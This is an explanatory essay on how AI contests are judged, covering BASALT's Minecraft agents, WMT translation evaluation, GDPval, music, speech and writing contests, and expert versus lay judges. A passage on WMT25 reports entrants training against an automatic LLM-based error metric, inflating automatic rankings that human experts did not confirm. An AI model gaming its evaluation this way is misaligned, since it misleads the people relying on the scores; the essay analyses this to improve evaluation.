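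AIcrowd's *Welcome to NeurIPS 2022* had offered $100,000 to any team if judges preferred its agent to human players at least half the time on three of the four tasks. Judging by the final scores, no team came close.

GoUp's victory was much more secure than KAIROS's had been. It beat every other team on three tasks and lost to UniTeam only at finding caves, and it would still have won if any one of the four tasks had been left out. But its score of 0.73 doesn't mean it was better than KAIROS, which scored 0.67, because each score is relative to that year's entrants.

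### Winning with scripts

When the contest launched in 2021, one of its designers defended its permissive rules in *BASALT: A Benchmark for Learning from Human Feedback*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. A commenter suspected that teams might complete tasks as simple as *MakeWaterfall* with hand-written heuristics that would be useless for anything harder. The designer was a little worried about this too, but predicted that "heuristics won't suffice either" unless a team put a lot of effort into them.

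The winners in both years relied heavily on heuristics. In 2021, the KAIROS team trained a classifier on about 82,000 human-labelled images to recognise features such as caves, mountains and animals. A hand-written program used the classifier's output to decide what the agent should do next. The agent had learned to navigate by imitating people, but scripts handled most other steps. GoUp took a similar approach in 2022, using a version of VPT to walk around and trained image detectors to spot caves, animals and flat ground. Once the agent found a building site, scripts built the pillars, walls and door.

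The designer was partly right, since both teams put in a lot of effort and used learning for navigation. But for the building itself, scripts beat everything that other teams' agents had learned. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024), a thesis by a member of the third-placed team, gives one reason. The baseline agent could see only a short stretch of its recent past, which made it bad at following long plans, whereas a script keeps track of which wall comes next.

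The organisers had expected some conflict between the contest's purpose and what the judges would reward, so they set aside $5,000 for research prizes. Five advisers each read descriptions of the methods, watched the agents and gave $1,000 to one team. Two chose UniTeam, whose agent searched recordings of human play for the moment most like its current situation and copied what the person had done. Two chose KABasalt and one chose KAIROS. Both of these teams tried to learn from people's preferences between videos. In the judges' ranking, KAIROS scored −0.36 and KABasalt −0.38, slightly below the baseline that the organisers had given every team. KAIROS had won with scripts the year before, but lost to scripted agents when it took an approach closer to the contest's purpose.

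The judges answered the question they were asked, so they weren't at fault. A video of a house being built looks the same whether the agent learned to build it or a programmer specified every block. Milani and colleagues discuss stricter rules as an alternative to extra prizes, but such rules bring back the enforcement that human judging had made unnecessary.

Surprise tasks might have worked better. Another commenter on LessWrong suggested that the teams shouldn't know the tasks in advance, and the designer replied that people who build real AI systems know what those systems are for. That is a good answer for a contest to find the most useful product, but a weaker one for a contest meant to promote a general technique, because teams that know all four tasks can spend their time writing a script for each.

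### The BEDD dataset

After the second contest, the organisers released its judgements for others to use. *BEDD* (the BASALT Evaluation and Demonstrations Dataset), by Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, describes 361 hours of people doing the tasks and 273 hours of judging. The 3,049 comparisons took about 5.4 minutes each, far longer than most people would spend on an Arena vote.

Judges spent much of this time on extra questions. Besides choosing the better attempt and giving a reason, they answered at least one factual question, such as whether a player found a cave, and four to seven comparative ones, such as which player seemed more human. The dataset contains 27,905 of these answers, about nine for each pair of videos.

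The extra answers show why one attempt beat another. GoUp created waterfalls almost as often as the human players did, but judges thought much less of the places it chose and the pictures it took. A test that recorded only whether a waterfall existed would have made GoUp look nearly as good as the human players. The answers also have to be read together. An agent that presses random buttons does very little harm to a village, so it does well on the question about harm, and only the other answers show that it achieved nothing.

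The written reasons were more useful for catching careless judges than for ranking agents. The organisers used software to label these reasons as positive or negative, and found no significant difference between comparisons involving GoUp and those involving the random agent.

The dataset also partly solves the problem that scores from different years don't match. It includes videos of 17 players: 13 teams' agents, the baseline, the random agent and the two humans. A researcher with a new agent can run it on the same seeds and pay judges to compare it with these, without repeating the whole contest. Milani and colleagues ask anyone who does so to leave the game unmodified, let the agent see only what is on the screen, and use human judges and TrueSkill for the final result. New judges may have different tastes from the original 65, so repeating some comparisons between old agents would be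 a sensible check.

### Later agents and missing judges

Later researchers have found the tasks more useful than the judges. UniTeam's follow-up, *Zero-shot Imitation Policy via Search in Demonstration Dataset* (2024), reprinted the contest's ranking, but its new experiment counted how often agents found a cave on 20 seeds.

The most thorough reuse was *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (October 2026), which tested an agent called Mirror on the 11 seeds for each task from 2022. Mirror generates a short video of what a good player would do next, then works out which buttons to press to reproduce that video. For each task, the video generator first trained on recordings of people, and Mirror then learned the controls from about five hours of its own play. The researchers replaced the judges with pass-or-fail tests, which they considered fairer. A waterfall passes if the agent places the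 water and is looking at the waterfall when the attempt ends, whether or not it is beautiful.

| Task | Mirror | UniTeam (2022) | GoUp (2022) | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FindCave* | 82% | 64% | 36% | 95% |
| *MakeWaterfall* | 36% | 0% | 36% | 100% |
| *CreateVillageAnimalPen* | 0% | 0% | 18% | 95% |
| *BuildVillageHouse* | 0% | 0% | 91% | 100% |

With 11 seeds, one extra success adds nine percentage points, so only large differences mean much. Mirror is close to human players at finding caves and matches GoUp's scripts at waterfalls. A version trained with recordings of players' button presses did slightly better on both. None of the learned agents in the comparison built an acceptable pen or house. The comparison covers specialised Minecraft agents and leaves out today's strongest general-purpose models, so it doesn't show that the building tasks are beyond current AI.

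These results also allow a rough check on the 2022 judges. Wherever the pass rates of GoUp and UniTeam differ, the judges ranked the two in the same order, which suggests that they could recognise success. On the house task, GoUp passed 91% of the time and humans 100%, but the judges gave GoUp 1.11 and the humans about 2.3. The judges also had to consider whether the house suited its village and was in a sensible place, and the scripted houses were much worse on those criteria.

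Other recent Minecraft benchmarks also use tests that a program can run. *MC-EvoBench* (2026) has 80 tasks with computable endpoints, including one to build a lit shelter, which passes or fails by a rule about its structure and lighting. *MineExplorer* (2026) scores agents by whether they reach set milestones, and people check that the tasks are reasonable and that the automatic scores match what the videos show. Such tests are easy to repeat, and researchers can compare their results from one year to the next, which they cannot do with BASALT's scores. The tests suit tasks with a clear end state, but the shelter rule does not check whether the shelter looks good.

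People still judge Minecraft builds by their looks on MC-Bench, a website where AI models write code to build objects from prompts such as "a coffee mug". Visitors vote without knowing which model made which build. The Coding Love's *This site pits AIs against each other to build Minecraft models* describes the site as more fun than traditional benchmarks. That helps attract voters, but the site again relies on judges whom nobody has selected.

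*Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) also used recruited judges, but set a higher entry requirement. People had to judge whether agents had followed instructions in commercial video games, because many of these games give no usable signal of success. Each judge had played the game for at least 16 hours, and typically five judges rated each video. They marked each attempt as a success or failure instead of comparing pairs, and failed any agent that did something irrelevant first, even if it went on to complete the task.

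## The case for expert judges with written criteria

Most people who have played Minecraft can tell a well-built house from a pile of blocks. Translations and contracts are harder to judge, because a layperson may not notice the worst mistakes in them. Some organisers therefore use fewer judges, choose them for their skill, and have them record errors under written criteria so that others can check the verdict. Machine translation has the longest record of this approach, through WMT, a yearly conference whose contests began in 2006.

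### From overall marks to marked errors

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) traces how WMT's judging changed. At first, participants scored translations for meaning and fluency. From 2008 to 2016 they ranked the translations instead, and from 2017 judges gave marks from 0 to 100. WMT couldn't afford professional translators, so it used researchers and crowd workers. That was good enough while machine translations were poor, but as they improved, the differences between them became too small to distinguish from the judges' errors.

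Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which came out of European research projects between 2012 and 2018, replaces the overall mark with a list of errors. The judge highlights each error and gives it a category and a severity. A major error may mislead the reader, while a minor one is noticeable but harmless.

Take an invented example. A German source reads "Die Firma will den Vertrag Ende März kündigen", which means that the company wants to terminate the contract at the end of March. An entrant translates it as "The company wants to renew the contract at end of March", with no full stop. Under the weights that Freitag and colleagues chose, a judge might mark it like this:

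| Error | Category | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "renew" for *kündigen* | Accuracy: mistranslation | Major | 5 |
| "at end of March" | Fluency: grammar | Minor | 1 |
| Missing full stop | Fluency: punctuation | Minor | 0.1 |

The sentence scores 6.1 on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst). A reader without German would probably think it nearly flawless, but a translator sees that it reverses the company's decision. Anyone with a dictionary can confirm this error, but they would have no specific claim to check if the translator had only given the sentence 60 out of 100.

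### Professionals change the order

Freitag and colleagues tested the method on translations from the 2020 contest. For each of two language directions, six professional translators marked the errors in ten sets of translations, some by machines and some by people. Three of the six judged each segment (a sentence or so). Other professionals gave the same segments a simple score from 0 to 6, as did crowd workers. The table shows the resulting ranks for English to German.

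| Entrant | WMT's original rank | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Human A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human P | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Tohoku | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| OPPO | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| eTranslation | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Tencent | 6 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Huoshan | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Online-B | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Online-A | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Human P is a translation that linguists reworded as freely as they could. WMT's judges ranked it last, but the professionals preferred it to every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers favour literal translations, which are easier to check.

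WMT's original ranking had weaknesses besides its judges. It was based on less than half a rating per segment for this direction, and on different documents for different entrants. The two middle columns make a fairer comparison because both groups used the same scale, although three professionals rated each segment and only one crowd worker did. The two groups ranked the entrants in a fairly similar order, but the crowd's average marks ranged only from 4.85 for the worst machine to 5.31 for the best human, while the professionals' ranged from 3.32 to 5.16. So the crowd could tell that the human translations were better, but missed most of what was wrong with the machine translations.

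Crowd workers did worse on Chinese to English, where WMT had asked them to compare each translation with a human reference translation instead of the Chinese original. They ranked the other human translation last of nine and an entrant called DiDi second. Under MQM, that human translation ranked second of ten and DiDi ranked ninth.

The last two columns of the table are nearly identical, so most of the improvement in the ranking came from hiring professionals rather than from having them mark errors. Freitag and colleagues say that simple scores from professionals seem sufficient for a contest like WMT, and recommend MQM for separating entrants that are very close.

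Marking errors lets outsiders recalculate the ranking with different weights and see how much it depends on the organisers' choices. Freitag and colleagues gave minor punctuation errors a weight of only 0.1 because these rarely affect meaning and are easy to correct automatically. Tohoku, the best machine entrant for German, made far more of them than its closest rivals. If each had counted as a full point, Tohoku's error score would have been about 2.6 instead of 2.02, according to a rough calculation from the published category scores, placing it behind OPPO and eTranslation at about 2.4. The low weight seems right, since the professionals who gave only an overall mark also put Tohoku first among the machines.

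### Experts need time

Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, suspected that even WMT's newer judging was too hurried. They took eight English-to-Russian translations from the 2024 contest, seven by machines and one by a person, and had two groups judge them again. The first group, in-house evaluators with good English, essentially followed WMT's procedure. The second group, 13 professional translators, used a more detailed procedure called RATE.

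| Judges | Median time per segment | Errors found per segment |
|---|---|---|
| WMT's | 34 seconds | 0.65 |
| In-house evaluators | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 |
| Professional translators | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 |

The in-house translators found five times as many errors as WMT's judges under almost the same rules, so the choice of judges and the time they took mattered more than the procedure. Some of the extra marks may be quibbles, but together they helped to separate the entrants. The translators' scores sorted the eight entrants into seven distinct groups, while WMT's scores on the same texts left seven of the eight statistically indistinguishable.

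### The latest WMT contests

WMT now mostly uses a shorter form of MQM called Error Span Annotation (ESA). Judges mark each error as major or minor, without classifying its type, and then score the segment from 0 to 100. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2025 judges were mostly professional translators, linguists or experienced evaluators. Human translations were in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the other models in 14.

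Some of the judging behind this apparent reversal of the 2020 result was very quick. For English to Ukrainian, judges spent about 0.3 seconds per word of the original, which is hardly enough to read the original and the translation once each. If hurried judges miss subtle errors, as Popov and colleagues found, the machines' lead over people is less certain than the differences between machines.

For the 2026 contest, WMT (2026) announced "contrastive" judging, in which judges see several translations of the same text together. It also planned to have people judge every entrant except obviously broken ones, and to count an ignored instruction, such as a request for formal language, as an error.

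*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested written criteria with professional translators from English to Japanese. The judges marked errors and gave scores, using a written definition for each range of scores. A score of 45–60, for example, means that the main ideas come across but the text needs substantial revision. Showing three translations at once cut the average time per segment from 78 seconds to 54 and reduced the typical gap between two judges' scores from 20 points to 17. The main risk is that a strong translation makes the others shown with it look worse, but Zouhar and colleagues found only a very small effect.

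*In the Blind* (2026), by Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, analyses the published judgements from the 2026 contest, which they had entered. The data cover 48 systems, 383 judges and 561,481 marked errors. Translations that people wrote from scratch had the highest average score, but they were available for only some language pairs, so they weren't compared with all the machines on equal terms.

The other places depended heavily on how the scores were averaged. Machine translations that people had corrected came eighth when every segment counted equally and second when every document counted equally. The same change moved Kanojia and colleagues' entry from 13th to 20th. Counting documents equally gave speech more weight, because each spoken clip was a document with one segment, while a software document could contain 37. Clips made up a fifth of their entry's segments but two thirds of its documents,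 and the entry was weakest on speech. As in BASALT, the organisers' choice of average can move an entrant several places, however good the judges are.

### GDPval and professional work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) extends expert judging to office work. Its 1,320 tasks cover 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy, and they require products such as documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work.

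According to the research institute Epoch AI, an expert in the field receives the task and two unlabelled pieces of work, one by a model and one by a human professional, and decides whether the model's work wins, ties or loses. Like the human players in BASALT, the professional's work helps show how good the models are, as well as how they rank against each other.

Experts agreed with one another about 71% of the time. That is clearly better than chance but far below what a settled professional standard would produce, so the result for a single task means little.

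In the first results, from autumn 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying just under half of its comparisons. GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% that December, and *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) sets out to interpret that figure. It includes ties, although people often call it a win rate. If 20 of those 71 points were ties, for example, the model would have won 51% of comparisons and lost 29%. The figure is also a year old, so it probably understates what current models can do.

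Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, publishes a separate ranking called GDPval-AA. Claude Opus 4.8 led it in June 2026 with 1,890 points, but that score doesn't measure how often a professional would have done better.

GDPval is better evidence for using experts than for using written criteria. Its headline figure comes from experts' overall choices between pieces of work, so an accountant who picks a spreadsheet for its layout counts the same as one who picks it because the other has a wrong total. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude did especially well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy. Which model wins therefore depends partly on how much each expert cares about appearance, and a win, tie or loss doesn't record that.

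### Researchers as voters

*SciArena* (2025) describes a science arena that relies on expert judges but has no fixed tasks. Researchers ask their own questions, read two long answers with references, and vote for the better one. Because they know their fields, they are more likely than Arena's general public to notice when an answer misrepresents a study. But a vote doesn't record whether the researcher opened any of the references, and a confident summary can impress a busy scientist as easily as anyone else. An error list like MQM's would help, because one person can mark a claim that the cited paper doesn't support and another can check it.

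### Cost and small panels

Expert judging is expensive. The MQM guidelines estimate about $1 per segment for three judges, though this varies a lot. At that rate, the 2020 translations would have cost about $1,400 per entrant for German and $2,000 for Chinese, compared with about $100 per submission in BASALT's first year. Popov and colleagues' translators judged 3,976 segments from eight entrants in one language direction, which is roughly 400 hours of work at their median speed.

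Organisers can save money by showing translations side by side, or by asking professionals for simple marks when they need only a ranking. They can also use machine judges, which *Beyond Prompts* (2026) puts at about a twentieth of the cost. Whether expert judging with written criteria is worth the expense depends on how close the entrants are. A crowd can cheaply identify a bad translator, but adding more careless votes won't separate two good ones if the voters can't see the errors that distinguish them.

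High costs lead to small panels, in which one judge's habits matter more. In Freitag and colleagues' study, the harshest of the six judges for Chinese gave nearly 80% more error points than the mildest. This had little effect on the ranking because each judge marked all ten entrants on the same documents, so a harsh judge was harsh to all of them. In a contest that gives different entrants to different judges, an entrant's rank can depend on which judge it gets.

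WMT's 2025 panels ranged from one judge to 40. Kocmi and colleagues measured agreement as a correlation, where 1 means that judges' scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. Agreement was 0.96 among the three judges for Egyptian Arabic, 0.17 among the four for Maasai, and 0.28 among the 40 for Japanese. The results list a single judge for two language pairs, so agreement can't be measured for those.

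Written criteria don't remove these disagreements. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compared the errors different people marked in the same translations. On a scale where 1 means identical marks, the overlap was at most 0.51. This weakens the claim that criteria make a verdict checkable, because checking the errors a judge marked doesn't reveal the ones the judge missed. Better instructions may help. When Zouhar and colleagues added clearer guidelines, a tutorial and defined score ranges to ordinary ESA, the typical gap between two judges fell from 15.9 points to 13.4, although judging took slightly longer.

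### Shared tastes and missing criteria

Experts can also agree with one another but disagree with the people who will use the work. In GDPval, professionals set the tasks, produced the human work and judged the results. If members of an occupation like a certain format out of habit, a model that uses it will do well whether or not clients find it useful. Hiding who produced each piece doesn't prevent this. The best answer is to divide the judging between experts and users. A translator should decide whether a translated contract is accurate, but ordinary readers are better judges of whether a translated story is enjoyable.

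Criteria can leave out that pleasure. In the 2025 contest, literary texts received the highest scores of any type, although literature is notoriously hard to translate. Kocmi and colleagues give two possible reasons. They had selected difficult texts for the other types but had too few stories to do the same. Judges who look for errors may also give high scores to a translation that has none, even if it loses the author's voice.

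Organisers can revise written criteria once someone spots a gap. Popov and colleagues complain that MQM has dozens of categories but none for needless repetition, and that it allows only two levels of severity, major and minor. RATE therefore has five levels and scores accuracy and fluency separately. They found that the best machines may have overtaken the human translator in accuracy while still lagging in fluency, a difference that a single score would have hidden.

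### Training to the criteria

Published criteria also show entrants what to aim for. Before the human judging in 2025, WMT ranked entrants by automatic measures, one of which used a language model to mark errors as an ESA judge would. Kocmi and colleagues note that some participants had used that measure as a reward in training. The entrant Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but human judges ranked it considerably lower. The organisers had warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that the automatic scores might favour systems that generate several translations and use similar measures to pick one.

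This is a good argument for keeping human experts, who weren't fooled by what had inflated the automatic scores. It is a weaker argument against written criteria. An entrant that learns to avoid mistranslations has become a better translator, if a competent judge checks the meaning. The danger is greater when developers can practise against an imperfect copy of the judge. WMT uses new texts every year and decided not to release a preliminary automatic ranking for 2026. OpenAI has published 220 of GDPval's tasks and an automated grader, so developers can practise with both. Results on the 1,100 unpublished tasks are therefore harder to inflate.

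## Contests in music, writing, speech and images

Unlike translations, songs and stories have no original text to check them against, so organisers of creative contests have to decide what judges should assess instead. A jury and an audience can end up assessing different things.

### Jury and audience at the AI Song Contest

The Dutch public broadcaster VPRO launched the AI Song Contest in 2020, for songs that teams write with the help of AI. The public decided half the result by giving each entry up to three points for the song, its lyrics, its originality and its "Eurovisionness". A panel of AI experts decided the other half by judging how the teams had used AI. Under the rules, teams earned panel points for creating more of the music with AI and lost points for human interventions.

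A team that rewrote a dull machine-made chorus could therefore score higher with the public but lower with the panel. The panel gave its full 12 points to a song by Dadabots and Portrait XO, which got only 7.4 from the public. "Beautiful the World", by the Australian team Uncanny Valley, won with 10 points from the panel and 9.8 from the public.

The jury's criteria have changed since 2020. In 2022, 30 specialists assessed the music, the algorithms and code behind each song, and the team's creative process (Euronews, 2022), while most of the public presumably just listened to the songs. The AI Song Contest's criteria for teams include the quality of the collaboration between people and AI, attention to diversity and ethics, and the legal use of training data. Teams lost points for human work in 2020 but can earn points for it under these criteria.

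The two verdicts differed widely in the 2025 final. The table lists the top five of the ten finalists, as reported in ESCXTRA's *Genealogy from Brazil win the AI Song Contest 2025 in Amsterdam* (2025).

| Team | Jury | Public | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genealogy | 7.8 | 10.7 | 18.6 |
| Nikki | 10.5 | 7.7 | 18.2 |
| Auditory Nerve | 6.7 | 10.5 | 17.2 |
| DADABOTS | 8.5 | 7.2 | 15.7 |
| HEL9000 | 8.2 | 7.3 | 15.5 |

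The 29 jurors preferred three other finalists to the winner. They put Auditory Nerve last of the ten, but the public put it second. Across all ten finalists, the correlation between the two scores is about −0.2, so a song's jury score was not a useful predictor of its public score. The two scores counted equally. If the jury had counted for about 53% of the result instead of 50%, Nikki would have won, and there is no obvious musical reason to prefer either figure.

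This probably exaggerates the disagreement, because the jury had already picked the finalists, removing the songs it thought worst, and the public may have disliked those songs too. In 2021, when the contest had no semifinal, the University of Amsterdam (2021) found that the jury and the voters generally agreed, although each had a different favourite.

Another problem with the 2021 vote was that its 3,759 voters rated an average of only 1.6 songs each, and many of them may have come to support a particular team. A song could therefore beat a better one because its voters were more generous. The organisers calculated an unofficial score that estimates how each song would have done if every voter had rated every song. This reduced what they called the "groupie effect" and matched the jury's scores more closely, which suggests that some of the apparent difference in taste between the voters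 and the jury came from who had rated which songs.

According to the AI Song Contest's *The 2024 Finalists*, people could vote for as many of the ten finalists as they wanted. Listeners could therefore support every song they thought deserved it, though fans of one entry could still vote for it alone.

### Separate questions for separate qualities

Judges who answer one overall question have to decide for themselves how much each quality matters. In the GENEA Challenge, a contest for systems that generate gestures for a talking virtual character, the organisers ask separately whether the character moves like a real person and whether its gestures fit its words, because a character can move realistically while making gestures unrelated to what it says.

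*The DiffuseStyleGesture+ entry to the GENEA Challenge 2023* (2023) reports that judges used a sliding scale to rate how human-like the motion looked. To test how well the motion fit the speech, the organisers showed judges two videos with the same soundtrack and asked "Which character's motion matches the speech better". Judges chose from five answers, ranging from "Left is clearly better" to "Right is clearly better".

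Both videos used motion from the same system. In one, the character made the gestures generated for that speech, and in the other, gestures generated for a different speech. The two clips should look about equally human, so a preference for the matching one must come from how well its gestures fit the speech. If a system ignores the speech, judges will choose between its clips more or less at random. *The GENEA Challenge 2023* (2023) adds a third question, about whether the gestures suit the behaviour of the other person in the conversation.

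The separate questions produced very different results in the previous round, *The GENEA Challenge 2022*. Its report, *Evaluating gesture generation in a large-scale open challenge* (2023), found that the best synthetic motion looked at least as human as recordings of real people, but that synthetic gestures fitted the speech much less well than human ones. If the organisers had asked only about human-likeness, they could have concluded that the problem was solved.

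The Blizzard Challenge is a long-running contest for synthetic speech. According to *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026), its organisers first tried to go beyond naturalness and measure several dimensions only in 2013. They had already tested whether listeners could understand the words, though a voice that is easier to understand doesn't necessarily sound more human. In 2010 they added background noise to the recordings, and listeners understood one system better than natural speech because it imitated the way people change their voices in noisy places.

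By 2021, paid listeners, online volunteers and speech experts rated each voice from 1 to 5 for naturalness and, separately, for similarity to the original speaker (*DelightfulTTS*, 2021). They also typed out sentences after hearing them once. Microsoft's entry scored highest for naturalness, and its scores did not differ significantly from the real speaker's.

Results from 2023 are a reason to treat that finding with caution. *MuLanTTS* (2023) reports that when listeners marked one clip at a time, another Microsoft entry scored 4.3 for naturalness and the human recording 4.4. The organisers also used a test called MUSHRA, in which listeners rate several versions of a sentence together, including an unlabelled copy of the human recording. On that test the entry scored 0.75 and the recording 0.94, so the gap grew from 2.5% of the scale to 19%. Listeners may find a synthetic voice natural until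 they hear a person say the same thing, so a claim that a voice is as natural as a human's should include the test used.

Experts are not always harsher than other listeners. *Generative Adversarial Training for Text-to-Speech Synthesis Based on Raw Phonetic Input* (2023) reports that speech experts gave another 2023 entry better marks than other listeners did, although its developers had expected experts to notice its artificial sounds. This is only one system, but it is a reason not to assume that experts are stricter by a fixed amount.

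Public arenas mostly go back to asking voters a single question. On Arena's text-to-image board, one vote covers both whether a picture matches the prompt and whether it looks good, so when training on votes lifted FLUX.2-dev to second place, the ranking alone couldn't show which had improved. *Music Arena* (2025) describes a similar site for music, where visitors enter a prompt and compare two generated tracks. The site also records how people listen, which should help researchers spot votes from people who barely heard one of the tracks. It collects written comments too, but these are much harder to turn into a ranking than answers to set questions.

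### Marks that mean the same every year

Entrants in the Generative Design in Minecraft competition (GDMC) write a program that can build a settlement on any landscape. Under the original rules in *Generative Design in Minecraft (GDMC), Settlement Generation Competition* (2018), the organisers run every program on the same three maps, which entrants haven't seen, and give the judges the anonymised results. The judges also see the unaltered maps, so they can tell what each program did with the land.

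Judges score four qualities from 0 to 10:

- adaptability, or how well the settlement suits the landscape
- functionality, or what it offers to players and villagers
- narrative, or how well it suggests a history and inhabitants
- aesthetics

The scale has fixed meanings. According to *The AI Settlement Generation Challenge in Minecraft* (2021), a report on the first contest, the lowest score means the entry shows no consideration of the quality being judged. The highest means work that might win a design prize if a group of city planners and architects had spent a year on it. These descriptions are meant to stop judges from giving the best entry a 10 merely because it beat the others.

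They also allow comparisons between entries from different years, according to *Believable Minecraft Settlements by Means of Decentralised Iterative Planning* (2023). The paper uses this to show that its program greatly improved on the previous best marks, with 6.83 for narrative and 7.08 for aesthetics.

However, the comparison is only reliable if judges remember how they applied the scale. *Comparing PCG metrics with Human Evaluation in Minecraft Settlement Generation* (2021) reports that 8 judges returned scores in 2018, 11 in 2019 and 8 in 2020. On a panel of eight, one judge who gives a 9 instead of a 5 raises the average by half a point. Judges may also become harder to impress after seeing several years of better settlements. Judging is also a lot of work. *Automated Isovist Computation for Minecraft* (2022) notes that the contest received 20 submissions in 2021. At three maps each,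 a judge would have to walk through 60 settlements.

Speech researchers have tried comparing different years more directly. *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?* (2021) collected recordings from six Blizzard contests, three contests for converting one voice into another, and some open-source systems, for a total of 187 systems including natural speech. Each of 304 new listeners rated one clip from every system, and the new results correlated strongly with the original ones within each contest. GDMC could do the same by adding a few old settlements to each year's judging.

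### Expert and ordinary readers

In the song contest, it is hard to tell whether the jury and the public had different tastes or answered different questions. Experiments on writing can distinguish these explanations, because researchers can give experts and ordinary readers the same texts and ask them the same question.

In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (2021), Karpinska and colleagues found that English teachers' marks distinguished machine-written stories from human ones, but Mechanical Turk workers' marks did not, even after strict screening. The workers did better when they saw a machine's story beside a human's, much like the listeners in the Blizzard test. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites other work in which such workers judged a text more by its form than by its content.

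Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) ran a larger test with much better models in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. Writers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) degree and AI models each wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 college-educated general readers compared the excerpts in pairs without knowing who had written them. They chose the better-written excerpt and the one closer to the author's style, making 10,920 judgements in all.

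The researchers prompted GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with the same instructions the writers received. They also fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 authors. The table shows how often readers chose the AI's excerpt. The figures for prompted AI are calculated from the published odds ratios.

| AI and question | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
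|---|---|---|
| Prompted, quality | 27% | 57% |
| Prompted, style | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned, quality | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned, style | 74% | 80% |

With prompting alone, the two groups would have picked different winners on quality. The experts chose the human excerpt a little under three times as often as the AI's. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe this preference as six- to eight-fold, which makes it sound stronger than it was. Their odds ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI's excerpt by the odds of choosing the human's, which squares the ordinary odds.

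After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI, general readers by a wider margin. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) compared MFA writers with AI in the same way but counted majority verdicts. It found that the gap between experts and lay judges on quality shrank from 38.7 percentage points to 6.7. It found no significant difference between the groups after fine-tuning, while Chakrabarty and colleagues still did. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* was the smaller study, with only 90 comparisons per group after fine-tuning, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

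The experts in the larger study were also the competing writers, although nobody judged their own excerpt. They may have recognised and rewarded the habits of people with the same training. If so, their later preference for the fine-tuned AI would be more impressive, because it went against that bias.

*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) offers an explanation for the split between the groups. It models each reader's verdict as a weighted sum of a text's features and finds two main types of reader. One type, mostly lay readers, gives more weight to readability and rich language. If that is right, the average verdict depends on how many of each type the organisers recruited. The general readers also hardly agreed with one another, so their majority preference is a poor guide to any one reader's taste.

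### Knowing that a machine made it

Most of these contests hide who or what made a work, because knowing this can change how people judge it. In a 2024 poetry experiment, Porter and Machery found that readers rated a poem lower when told that AI had written it, whether or not it had. Ordinary readers who weren't told who or what wrote the poems preferred AI poems even to Shakespeare's.

Even when the label is hidden, experts may recognise AI writing and mark it down. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran the excerpts through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, and it flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted excerpts, the more strongly Pangram rated a text as AI-written, the less often MFA-trained readers chose it. This link was much weaker among general readers. The experts may have recognised the AI writing, or they may just have disliked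 its clichés, which they would also dislike in a person's work. The measured features of style, mainly clichés, explained only about 16% of the effect, so the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

The AI Song Contest can't hide the use of AI from its jury, because the jury judges how teams used it. In 2020 the panel relied partly on documents in which teams explained which parts came from AI and which from people, according to Utrecht University's *Utrecht researchers join forces with rapper Willie Wartaal*. For 2026 the contest reserved the right to disqualify entries whose use of AI was difficult or impossible to assess. That rule encourages teams to write a full account, but the organisers still have to take much of it on trust, because they can't rerun a songwriting session the way BASALT's organisers could retrain an agent to check how it was made.

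The first AI Music Awards, in November 2026, let the artists judge one another. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Xania Monet Wins Four at the First AI Music Awards* that artists in the organisers' registry could vote for anyone except themselves. Every voter knows that AI is involved, so that fact can't favour one nominee over another. But voters also know the nominees' names, so an award for artist of the year may partly measure fame.

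### Choosing the best output before entry

Judges may be rating a person's taste as much as a machine's ability, even if they know nothing about how a work was made. In *AI Song Contest*, Huang, Koops and colleagues (2020) surveyed the 13 teams in the first contest and found that many generated material in bulk and then selected from it. One team generated more than 450 melodies and basslines, filtered the melodies with a program trained to recognise catchy songs, and gave those that passed to an artist. Another generated 10,000 lines of death-metal lyrics.

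Selection on this scale makes a large difference. If the quality of melodies follows a bell curve and the team can recognise the best of 450, that melody will be about three standard deviations above the average. The audience hears only that one. A rule that deducts points for human intervention is hard to apply to selection, because choosing a melody leaves no trace in the music.

GDMC prevents such selection by running each program on maps its developers haven't seen. Live arenas also prevent developers from picking by hand, since each visitor brings a new prompt. The University of Basel's 2025 contest for AI-generated Eurovision-style songs received 49 entries for 15 countries and, according to the university's *AI-ESC*, drew one per country at random for the final. The draw kept the organisers' taste out of the result but may have left out the best song, and entrants could still submit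 the best of many attempts.

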